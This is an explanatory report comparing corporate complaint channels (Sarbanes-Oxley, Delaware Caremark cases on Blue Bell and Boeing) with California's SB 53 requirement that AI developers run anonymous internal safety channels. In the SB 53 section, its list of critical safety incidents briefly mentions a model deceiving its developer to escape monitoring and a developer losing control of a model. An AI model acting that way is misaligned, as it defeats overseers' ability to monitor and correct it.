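| Only the two small complaints existed, and a filing mistake held them up | Deficiency | Management in writing; the committee learns that the auditor has written |
| The officer withheld all three, but internal audit's check works and the chief financial officer cannot interfere with it | Significant deficiency | The committee in writing |
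| The officer withheld all three, and no other control would reliably catch early sales | Material weakness | Management and the committee in writing, and investors through the adverse opinion |
| The same, and the auditor concludes that the committee's oversight is ineffective | Material weakness | The full board as well |

These grades are judgements, and competent auditors could disagree about them. The second case would be hard to grade any lower, though, because the officer withheld from the committee the information that the procedure exists to provide. If the auditor also confirms that the chief financial officer knowingly ordered the false entries, that fraud is itself an indicator of a material weakness.

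The auditor's opinion covers the company's controls as they stood on the last day of its financial year. The earlier failure need not affect the opinion if the company replaced the compliance officer in August and several months of records show complaints reaching the chair. But if the auditor finds the three complaints in January, the weakness still existed on 31 December, even if the company forwards them the next day.

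### No separate opinion on the hotline

The auditor in this example asked for the log. Another might have accepted the chair's answer, especially if management had also said there were no complaints. AS 2201 requires the auditor to gather enough evidence for an opinion on the company's controls overall, but not on each control. The auditor does not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, and may not issue a report stating that there were none.

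A favourable audit opinion is poor evidence that a hotline works, because even a disconnected telephone line, such as Soltes found at some companies, would seldom amount to a material weakness by itself. A board that wants assurance about its hotline has to commission a separate review. For the same reason, the Section 404 audit is a good precedent for having an outsider question an AI developer's directors every year about safety complaints, but a weak one for certifying that the complaint channel works.

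### When the auditor finds an illegal act

An auditor who learns of a serious violation may have to report it outside the company. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress added in 1995, sets out the steps. The same section (15 U.S.C. § 78j–1) now also contains the complaint procedure requirement.

1. An auditor who becomes aware of a possible illegal act must determine whether it is likely to have occurred and what it could do to the accounts, including through fines and damages. The auditor informs management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
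2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from the standard audit report.
3. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor may resign instead, but must still send the report.

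If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it does not, the auditor must do so by Wednesday. The company cannot keep the matter from the SEC by getting rid of its auditor at that point.

The deadlines are strict only at the end of the process. Before then, the auditor decides what counts as timely and appropriate action, and all three conditions in the second step must hold. A company that deals with the problem properly will usually have nothing to report to the SEC under this section. This gives directors a strong reason to act on what the auditor tells them, but a reluctant auditor can also find reasons to wait. Congress tried to reduce this reluctance by barring private lawsuits over what an auditor says in its report to the SEC. The SEC can also fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send that report.

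The first step covers violations of any law. Auditors must look for violations that directly and materially affect the figures, such as breaches of tax law, but the PCAOB staff's summary stresses that they must also evaluate any other possible violation that comes to their attention. A listed AI developer's auditor would not have to search for breaches of AI safety law, but an auditor who learned of a possible breach would have to look into it and, unless the breach was clearly inconsequential, make sure the audit committee knew. A developer's departure from its own safety framework would be an illegal act only if a law made the framework binding.

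### Matthew Lee's warning at Lehman Brothers

At the investment bank Lehman Brothers, an employee's warning reached the external auditor, but the audit committee heard only part of it. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reconstructed the events in his 2010 report.

Lehman used a transaction it called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter. It borrowed cash against securities but recorded the loan as a sale, used the cash to pay other debts, and took the securities back a few days later. In each of the first two quarters of 2008, this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet.

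Matthew Lee, a senior vice president in Lehman's finance division, wrote to senior managers on 16 May 2008 with several concerns about how the company recorded and valued its assets. The letter did not mention Repo 105. Lehman laid him off within weeks. The audit committee learned of the letter and wanted his allegations investigated. On 12 June, two of Lehman's auditors from Ernst & Young interviewed Lee, and according to one auditor's notes, he told them about Repo 105 and the $50 billion. Ernst & Young spoke to the audit committee the next day and did not mention Repo 105. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

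Valukas concluded that the evidence was enough to support a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young, partly because of how it had handled Lee's allegations. He was not deciding whether the firm was liable. Ernst & Young replied that it had discussed Lee's letter with the committee and that Lee had not mentioned Repo 105 in it. It also stood by its last full audit, for 2007. In 2015 it paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general over its work for Lehman, without admitting wrongdoing.

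The firm's reply about the letter is accurate but leaves out the interview. The committee had asked for an investigation of an employee's concerns but did not hear the most important thing he told the investigators. If the directors had known of it in June, they would have had three months to question the practice, though by then they probably could not have saved the bank.

In 2012, the PCAOB adopted AS 1301, which requires auditors to pass accounting complaints to the audit committee. That duty still might not cover a case like Lee's, because it concerns complaints that arise during an audit, and Ernst & Young interviewed him in the middle of the year, when auditors carry out only a limited review of the quarterly figures. The SEC has said that Section 10A does apply to illegal acts that an auditor discovers in a quarterly review. But it would have helped only if Ernst & Young had thought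 Repo 105 might be illegal, and the firm maintained that Lehman's accounting followed the rules.

### Inspections and the 2023 proposal

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits. In 2023 its inspectors began checking certain aspects of auditors' work on fraud and their communications with the audit committee in every audit selected, according to its *Staff Priorities for 2024 Inspections and Interactions With Audit Committees* (2023).

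*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by the SEC's chief accountant, said that inspections consistently found auditors responding inadequately to fraud risks and warning signs. Some had only asked questions when they should have tested the transactions. An auditor who asks about tips and accepts the answer without checking makes the same mistake. PCAOB staff have also described common deficiencies in auditors' communications with directors in an issue of *Audit Focus*. These findings concern fraud work and communications in general, so they do not show how often auditors mishandle complaints.

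In 2023 the PCAOB proposed to make auditors do more to identify, evaluate and report breaches of the law. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents accounting firms, supported modernising the standards but objected to how far the proposal would extend auditors' responsibilities. The accounting firm RSM US argued that management and lawyers were more likely than auditors to have the necessary expertise, and that investors might suffer if everyone expected too much of an audit. Accounting firms had an obvious interest in objecting, since they would have faced more work and more liability, but two of the PCAOB's own board members shared some of these concerns. The point about expertise is serious, because an accountant can usually recognise a false sale but may not recognise a breach of environmental law, let alone an inadequate test of an AI model.

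In November 2024, PCAOB staff published a summary of auditors' existing duties. The PCAOB (2024) said its discussions of the proposal had shown that such a summary might be useful. The proposal has not become a standard, and the PCAOB's current rules still refer auditors to the older standard on illegal acts.

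## Boards' duty to hear safety warnings under Delaware law

Section 301 gives employees a way to reach directors only with concerns about accounting. For product safety, the nearest equivalent is a duty set by judges in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about the company's most serious risks reaches them. In two cases since 2019, over contaminated ice cream and a badly designed aircraft, the judges let shareholders sue directors who allegedly had no system for receiving information about safety.

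### The Caremark duty

The duty takes its name from a 1996 decision about Caremark International by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes. The state's Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention.

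Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. The judge in the 1996 Caremark case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and Delaware judges still repeat the phrase.

Such a claim is also hard to bring. It belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can sue in the company's place only if they first give specific reasons to doubt that the board could decide impartially, for example because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. To find supporting facts, shareholders use their right under Delaware law to inspect company records. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages this way. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the right, mainly to formal board papers such as minutes and presentations.

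Many of the earlier cases concerned financial misconduct, and having an audit committee gave directors a good defence. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's then chief justice, Strine (2019), listed several such cases that failed. In one, managers had hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the court rejected the argument that a properly working committee must have known. A listed company's directors can nearly always point to that committee and the Section 301 complaint procedure as a system for hearing about accounting problems, but many boards had no similar system for safety.

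### Blue Bell's ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. From 2009, regulators repeatedly found faults at its plants, including condensation dripping into cartons. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers received the results, but the minutes of the 2014 board meetings do not mention them. The only discussion of food safety in that year's minutes concerned a report that an outside audit had gone well. The directors met on 19 February 2015 without discussing listeria, and the company began a recall four days later. Three people died, and Blue Bell laid off more than a third of its workforce.

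A shareholder sued, but the Court of Chancery dismissed his claim against the directors because it thought he was complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that the company had none. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2019, taking the facts he alleged as true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, but these kept managers informed rather than the board. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

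The directors answered that managers regularly told them about "operational issues". Strine replied that managers probably mention operations at every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean nothing if such reports satisfied it. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, and its directors had to at least try to monitor it.

Strine was describing reports from management to the board, and his reasoning did not depend on whether a plant worker could reach a director. A quarterly report from the vice president of operations might have satisfied the court, even though the shareholder accused him and one other executive of disregarding the contamination.

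### Boeing's missing committee and missing route

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings. Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed their oversight claim against the directors to proceed. The parties settled before trial, so the account below rests on allegations, though many drew on Boeing's own records.

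Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. It never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX while Boeing was developing the plane. Managers reported to the board on safety when they chose to, and their reports were favourable.

Employees' safety complaints went to a Safety Review Board, a group of middle managers with no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote to the programme's general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". At a meeting, the engineer said that the military had shut down operations over less, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Zurn noted that some complaints of this kind reached senior management but none reached the board. She found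 that the lack of a route for employees to reach the board "compounded" the lack of monitoring. This strengthened the case against the directors, but she did not rule that it would breach the duty on its own.

As a listed company, Boeing had to have a Section 301 procedure for employees to raise concerns about its accounting, but it had no equivalent for concerns about the safety of its aircraft.

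It is uncertain whether such a channel would have prevented the crashes, because the factory engineer was worried about production, not MCAS. But other engineers had seen the relevant weakness. In 2013 they proposed a feature to detect false sensor readings, and managers rejected it because of its cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 one of these engineers asked whether the aircraft was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. A director who heard that question would have had good reason to ask for an answer.

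The directors did get a warning two weeks after the first crash, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the new system. The board accepted the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe, and in February 2019 it formally put off any investigation of its own. The second aircraft crashed the next month. Zurn held that ignoring the first crash could be a separate breach of the duty. As at Enron, the directors had some of the information they needed but did not question management about it.

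### What the settlement required

Boeing had already changed its structure before the ruling. In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, and the company opened an online reporting portal called Speak Up. The company also set up a safety organisation that gave employees' complaints their first formal channel to the board.

The settlement followed in November 2021, and the court approved it in February 2022. The directors' and executives' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, less the lawyers' fees and expenses, according to The Columbian. The shareholders' law firm lists the other terms in Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Boeing had to:

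- appoint another director with aviation, engineering or product safety experience, and have at least three with such expertise;
- keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate;
- have its chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer report to the safety committee;
- disclose its safety improvements publicly;
- run an ombudsperson programme for five years, to give employees somewhere to take safety concerns.

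The Fire & Police Pension Association of Colorado (2021), one of the pension funds that had sued, called the ombudsperson programme "robust". The programme was weaker than the Section 301 model in two respects. Lieff Cabraser describes it as a channel for Boeing employees, but Carrier Management (2021) reported that it was for those who do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets some Boeing staff approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. The ombudsperson also reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, not to the directors. That officer must report to the safety committee, so a concern can still reach the committee, but through an executive.

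### What Boeing's employees told the expert panel

In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of safety management at companies authorised to do the FAA's certification work on large airliners, and the reviewers focused on Boeing. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024.

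The panel could not find a clear and consistent channel for safety reports. Employees did not know which of several systems to use or when. They distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently record what they heard, so the panel could not verify that anyone had tracked and resolved these concerns. People who submitted formal reports did not always learn the outcome. Managers who decided pay and promotions could also investigate reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitate to report.

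Boeing had reorganised the unit of more than 1,000 people that works on the FAA's behalf. The panel found that the reorganisation reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them, particularly in decisions on salaries and furloughs. Some of the unit's members described changes in their managers' behaviour, or new assignments they had not asked for. Executives had only a modest financial reason to care about safety, since product safety made up about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022.

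Boeing had had a safety committee and a reporting portal for more than four years by then. The findings are strong evidence that a board can create both without giving employees a channel they understand or trust, but much weaker evidence that the changes achieved nothing. The panel had no comparable interviews from before the crashes, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees. The findings also include no assessment of the ombudsperson programme and no count of the employee reports that reached the safety committee. Boeing may not know what the changes achieved either, since it provided no measures when the panel asked for evidence of how well those to the certification unit had worked.

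The panel recommended explaining when to use each system, recording concerns raised with managers, telling employees what happened to their reports and making investigations more independent. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking their completion.

### How little the courts ask

Based on the panel's findings, Boeing would probably satisfy the first part of the Caremark duty because it had a safety committee, officers who reported to that committee and a portal for employees. A shareholder who complained that employees didn't trust the portal would be arguing that the system worked poorly, but Strine wrote that the court was not examining how effective a system had been.

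The dismissed cases support the view that courts hold directors liable only for a total absence of oversight. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of General Motors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. The company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the shareholders were arguing for a better one. Courts also dismissed the claim in *Stone v. Ritter*, where a bank had paid $50 million over its employees' failure to comply with a federal banking law. Judges are restrained because, after a disaster, almost any reporting system looks inadequate, and few people would serve as directors if every failure could cost them their own money.

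A board can therefore considerably strengthen its legal position with a committee, a regular agenda item and careful minutes. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) told directors that, for litigation, documenting their oversight in a form shareholders could later see was perhaps even more important than the oversight itself.

Even with a committee in place, directors can still be liable for consciously ignoring a warning that reaches them, and a complaint recorded in the minutes is good evidence that they knew about it. A reporting channel therefore makes it harder for directors to do nothing. It also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to let managers filter complaints first, so that fewer warnings appear in the board's papers.

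### AI developers with a Delaware charter

The Caremark duty applies to companies that Section 301 does not cover. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was privately held. The directors of a privately held AI developer incorporated in Delaware have the same duty. A developer that sells little except access to its models also depends on one product, as Blue Bell did.

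It is less certain that a court would treat the safety of those models as mission critical. The judges in the ice cream and aircraft cases both relied on the detailed safety regulation of those products. If an AI developer's managers departed from its safety framework without breaking any law, directors could argue that they had taken a business risk. Citigroup's directors used a similar argument to defeat a claim over billions of dollars in subprime mortgage losses. The shareholders' argument becomes stronger as legislatures turn safety promises into legal obligations.

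Where the duty applies, it can require directors to set up a regular way of hearing about the main dangers of their company's models, and to respond when they learn of a serious problem. It does not require an anonymous channel, a deadline for handling reports or an investigator from outside management. It also does not help an engineer whose warning the company ignores, unless she owns shares, and even then any damages would go to the company. Shareholders sue after the company has suffered a loss, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

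Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is one, and it has also given powers to a body of financially disinterested trustees. Frazier (2026) discussed this arrangement with the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*. Public benefit status gives directors more freedom to put safety ahead of profit, and a shareholder could argue that a company that adopts a safety mission has made safety mission critical. But Delaware's statute on these companies does not require a channel for employees' warnings, and it gives members of the public no right to sue if directors neglect the public benefit.

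## Laws that require AI developers to run an internal safety channel

Under Delaware law, directors are expected to stay informed of their company's most serious dangers, but the company doesn't have to let engineers warn them anonymously. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, does require the largest AI developers to give some employees an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

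Most of SB 53 concerns what developers tell the public and the state. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and notify California's Office of Emergency Services of serious incidents. A separate provision, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, requires the employee channel.

### SB 53 beside Section 301

The table compares the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) with Section 301 and the SEC rule that implements it, Rule 10A-3.

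| | Section 301 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a channel | Companies listed on a US exchange | Large frontier developers |
| Who may report anonymously | Any employee | "Covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Subject | Questionable accounting or auditing | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules |
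| Privacy | Anonymous and confidential | Anonymous, with no mention of confidentiality |
| Notice to employees | None required | Posted at work or sent every year |
| Reply to the employee | None required | Monthly update |
| What directors receive | Whatever the audit committee arranges | Reports and responses, at least quarterly |
| Accused officers and directors | No rule | No duty to share the report with them |
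| Who owns the procedure | The audit committee | The company |
| Protection from retaliation | Section 806, for reports of fraud or breaches of SEC rules | The same section as the channel, for covered employees |
| Sanction | Delisting, after a chance to correct the defect | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to be required to run the channel. The list has almost certainly grown since. The San Francisco Public Press describes Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law.

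### The company owns the channel

The most important difference is who controls the procedure. Under Section 301 the audit committee must establish it, so independent directors decide who answers the hotline, who investigates and which reports, if any, they read themselves. Under SB 53 directors must receive the reports and the company's responses every quarter, but the company runs everything else, so its managers can choose who receives a report, who investigates it and who writes the response.

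SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may keep quiet if the process is run by the company's own lawyers or by an executive who might be accused in a report, and SB 53 does not prohibit either arrangement.

The institute also seems optimistic in thinking that quarterly sharing ensures the board has an accurate overview of employees' concerns. Suppose an engineer reports that her colleagues cut short a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a manager responds that the remaining questions were redundant. The directors get both the report and the response, which is far more than Enron's board got. But they may be unable to tell who is right, and SB 53 doesn't give them an investigator, an adviser or a budget, or require any of them to be independent of management.

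A developer can also wait up to three months to show its directors an employee's warning, although it must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The employee should receive two or three monthly updates during those three months, so she could learn that the company has closed the matter before any director knows she raised it.

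Officers receive the same quarterly information as directors. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the information with that person, but the law does not forbid it from doing so. The exception also helps only employees who know whom to accuse, as does Regis Corporation's exception for complaints about its chief financial officer.

SB 53's clearest improvement on Section 301 is its requirement for monthly updates. A company can send them to an anonymous reporter through the case-number systems that hotline companies already sell. If the updates show that nobody has acted, an engineer can take her concern to the authorities. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and a company could send her nearly the same update every month.

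Quarterly sharing also stops a cautious company lawyer from keeping warnings out of the board's papers. Directors of a Delaware company are then more exposed to a Caremark claim if they ignore a warning.

### Who may report, and about what

SB 53 opens its channel to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

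- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this causes injury or damage;
- a catastrophic risk results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, "responsible" could be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading counts anyone who works on information security as responsible for addressing the theft of model weights, while the narrow one covers only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which is correct. Until then, an engineer who wants to use the channel has to guess whether she is covered or rely on her employer to tell her.

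Earlier drafts covered every employee, contractor, corporate officer and board member. An expert panel convened by Newsom also recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the definition. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said afterwards he could not recall the details of the late changes.

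Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said developers worried about their trade secrets, and that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Wiener called the bill balanced and "light touch". Some defenders also had a political argument for the narrower version, since the governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill the year before. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while several business groups opposed it or wanted amendments.

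Gandhi's point is reasonable for disclosures to outsiders, which can expose secrets. It is a weak objection to a wider internal channel, because those reports stay inside the company. The legislature could have let every employee use the anonymous channel and still limited who may report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. A better reason for the limit, given by the Institute for Law & AI, is that people who work on these risks will probably write better-informed reports. But they are not always the ones who see the problem. For example, a software engineer who maintains the testing system may notice that somebody deleted the failed runs.

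Limiting the channel to covered employees also weakens its anonymity, because any report must have come from one of them. SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who sent a report.

Luskin (2025), a researcher at Princeton, also criticized the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk as arbitrary and hard to prove in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press). The risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. On a literal reading, an engineer who expects 49 deaths has no catastrophic risk to report. Section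 301 procedures have no such minimum, so an accountant can use one to report a questionable expense of any size.

The law covers reports of a "danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, which can exist long before anyone is hurt, and the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. Some of the criticism therefore goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press lists warnings made before any harm occurs as unprotected, and one campaigner it quotes thinks an employee must be able to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The employee does still have to consider whether the harm could reach the threshold, which would make many people hesitate.

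SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published safety framework or to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the framework promises a particular test and the company skips it, an engineer can report the violation without estimating how many people might die. This makes the catastrophic-risk threshold much less of an obstacle than its critics suggest, provided that the framework is specific. But developers write their own frameworks, and if one promises only "appropriate" testing, a violation is hard to show.

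However, that general law does not require the company to open its anonymous channel to employees who are not covered. It also generally excludes contractors, as does the Section 301 procedure's guarantee of anonymity. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, regard the loss of protection for outside evaluators as especially serious. These organisations test models for developers and have less reason to want a favourable result. Late amendments removed their protection, so a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from taking a concern even to the developer's own board.

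### What happens to an employee who reports

No frontier developer, even one too small to be required to run a channel, may retaliate against covered employees for making protected reports or use contracts to prevent such reports. The burden of proof closely follows Section 806 in favouring the employee.

An employee can also ask a California court for an immediate order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. To grant it, the judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Section 806 sends employees to the Department of Labor first, and given the department's early record, going straight to a judge could help employees considerably.

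SB 53's protection has a gap like the one between Section 301 and Section 806. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An engineer who properly reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion therefore has no claim under SB 53 if her identity becomes known and the company dismisses her.

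The retaliation clause protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. It does not mention directors either, but a board has authority over everybody in the company, so a letter to the whole board probably qualifies. A letter to one director is less certain to qualify, even if that director chairs the safety committee.

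Luskin objects that SB 53 lists fewer remedies than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. SB 53 mentions legal fees and court orders and leaves other remedies to the rest of California law. Unlike Section 806, it also leaves room for agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

Shares can matter more than salary to employees of AI developers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not expressly stop a company from taking back equity.

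California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of these protections. That is 0.002% of the revenue a company must have to count as a large frontier developer. Delisting under Section 301 has the opposite problem of being too severe to use. SB 53's transparency rules carry penalties of up to $1 million, which could apply if a developer describes the channel in its safety framework and then does not run it that way, since it has arguably broken the framework.

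### Developers that must also comply with Section 301

Several leading AI developers are listed companies or belong to one, and Section 301 already requires those companies to have an audit committee with a complaint procedure. They include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind) and SpaceX (the parent of xAI). Section 301 does not apply to OpenAI because its shares do not trade publicly. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI but is not its parent, and an OpenAI engineer can't rely on Microsoft's procedure to bring a concern to OpenAI's directors.

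Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). It needed a Section 301 procedure from its first day of trading, but as a new listing it has a one-year grace period to make every member of its audit committee independent.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, a company organised by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. This makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Anthropic's audit committee could therefore consist entirely of directors whom the founders did not elect and cannot remove, unlike that of an ordinary controlled company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela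 Amodei, the president, sit on the board but cannot serve on the audit committee because they are executives.

An engineer at a listed developer may thus have two anonymous reporting channels. The audit committee is responsible for the one on accounting, and management is responsible for the one on catastrophic risk. She might reasonably prefer the audit committee's channel for a safety concern, if she can show that the concern falls within its scope.

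### When a safety concern is also a disclosure concern

Listed developers make safety claims to investors. Anthropic's registration statement describes the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, an engineer who knows it skipped the tests has both a safety concern and evidence that the company misled investors.

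A report that a developer lied about safety testing is not automatically an accounting complaint, because the false claim can appear in a prospectus in which every figure is correct. It becomes an accounting matter if the false claim affects the figures. Suppose a developer sells a bank a $200 million contract that entitles the bank to a refund if the model has not passed a specified safety test. If the developer skipped the test and recorded the full $200 million as revenue, its accounts may be wrong, and an engineer's report about the skipped test belongs with the audit committee. If no contract mentions the test, skipping it may leave the accounts unchanged. The risk of a fine would rarely turn the report into an accounting matter, since SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is negligible for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

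The argument is stronger under the disclosure rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also makes chief executives and chief financial officers certify that their company has disclosure controls, the processes that bring information to the people who decide what investors must be told. These controls cover more than the accounts. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges that included a failure to collect and assess employees' complaints of workplace misconduct. The SEC reasoned that without those complaints, managers could not judge whether the company's statements about retaining staff were adequate. A developer that depends on customers trusting its models has at least as much reason to collect safety complaints.

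The Activision case was settled, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she saw no obvious limit to that reasoning. Executives are also responsible for disclosure controls, so a complaint handled through those controls may go to the company's lawyers and finance staff without reaching an independent director.

An engineer relying on Section 806 for protection would do best to point to a precise company statement, such as a promise to run a named test before every release. Courts often treat general commitments as too vague to mislead anyone, so a company that fears such claims can make its public statements vaguer. SB 53 makes being vague harder for large frontier developers, because they must publish a framework and may not make materially false statements about it.

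Even when the argument succeeds, investigators may examine whether the company misled investors about something that mattered to the share price, rather than the engineer's concern about whether the model was safe to release. A company could correct its prospectus, satisfy its audit committee and release the model anyway. The disclosure route is useful to an employee with no better option, but it is a poor substitute for a committee responsible for safety.

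### Other states, Europe and Congress

Illinois has come closest to copying California's channel. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, found that the bill also required notice to covered employees and an anonymous internal process.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law instead. That law protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It therefore protects an engineer in New York when she reports a wider range of dangers than one in California could, but the RAISE Act does not give her an anonymous channel.

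The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that employees use, yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy and the absence of retaliation. The code does not give independent directors control of the channel. The 2019 directive already generally requires all but small employers in the EU to have an internal channel. The EU's AI Office has also opened its own channel, and Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might turn to it if their government lacks the expertise to understand their concerns.

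U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, inside or outside the company, even if nobody has broken the law, but it would not require developers to set up a reporting channel. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that retaliation claims would follow the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes protecting employees who go public after internal or external reporting has failed, which would give companies a reason to make their own channels work.

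The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from 2026, could leave employees with less protection than they have now. It would ban retaliation for reporting breaches of federal AI law but would not require an anonymous internal process, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would also suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. California could argue that section 1107.1 regulates employment, not model development, but the draft could still suspend the rest of SB 53, including its transparency rules. Without those rules, many of the legal breaches that employees can now report would no longer be breaches.

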